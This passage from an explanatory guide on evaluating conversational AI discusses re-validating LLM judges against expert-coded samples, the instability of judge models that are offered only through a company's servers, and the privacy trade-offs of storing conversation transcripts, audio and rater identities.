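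For conversations, the expert-coded sample can serve as the fixed set, which the team needs anyway to measure the new judge's sensitivity and specificity. If the team has kept the transcripts, it can also run the new judge on past conversations and recalculate its figures from the beginning. Kim and colleagues similarly had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rate all their conversations. The two judges' scores for the voice models differed by 0.04 on average and put the models in the same order, though both judges could still make the same errors.

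A team that keeps a copy of a judge model's downloadable weights can keep using the same model. A model that a company offers only through its own servers may change or disappear, even if the team has recorded its exact name.

### The cost in privacy

Conversations are the most useful item to store and also the most sensitive. Before publishing their 400 conversations, Finch and colleagues repeatedly told the students that the text would become public, asked them not to reveal personal details, and suggested inventing some instead. They then read every conversation and anonymized the data.

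This works for 400 conversations with volunteers. No team could read 391,562 messages as carefully, and customers or patients talking to a chatbot about their own lives can't invent the details. Removing details afterwards can also destroy evidence. A message such as "I'll be with her soon" may be impossible to code once someone has removed every sign of who "her" refers to, although the sofa conversation loses nothing if the shop deletes the customer's address. Keeping only the quotations that support each label reduces the amount of personal material, but these may be the most private sentences in the conversation. Voices identify people too, so keeping audio to check a transcript adds to the risk.

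Raters also have some claim to privacy. Code names let an auditor track one expert's standard across the data, though in a team of three, colleagues will probably guess whose ratings are whose. If the LLM judge runs on an outside company's servers, evaluators also have to send that company each conversation, which they can avoid by using a downloaded model.

A team could keep the random sample that experts annotated for years under restricted access and delete the other transcripts after a few months. It could still test a new judge or a new code on the sample, but it could no longer search all its past conversations for a rare fault that nobody had thought to look for earlier.
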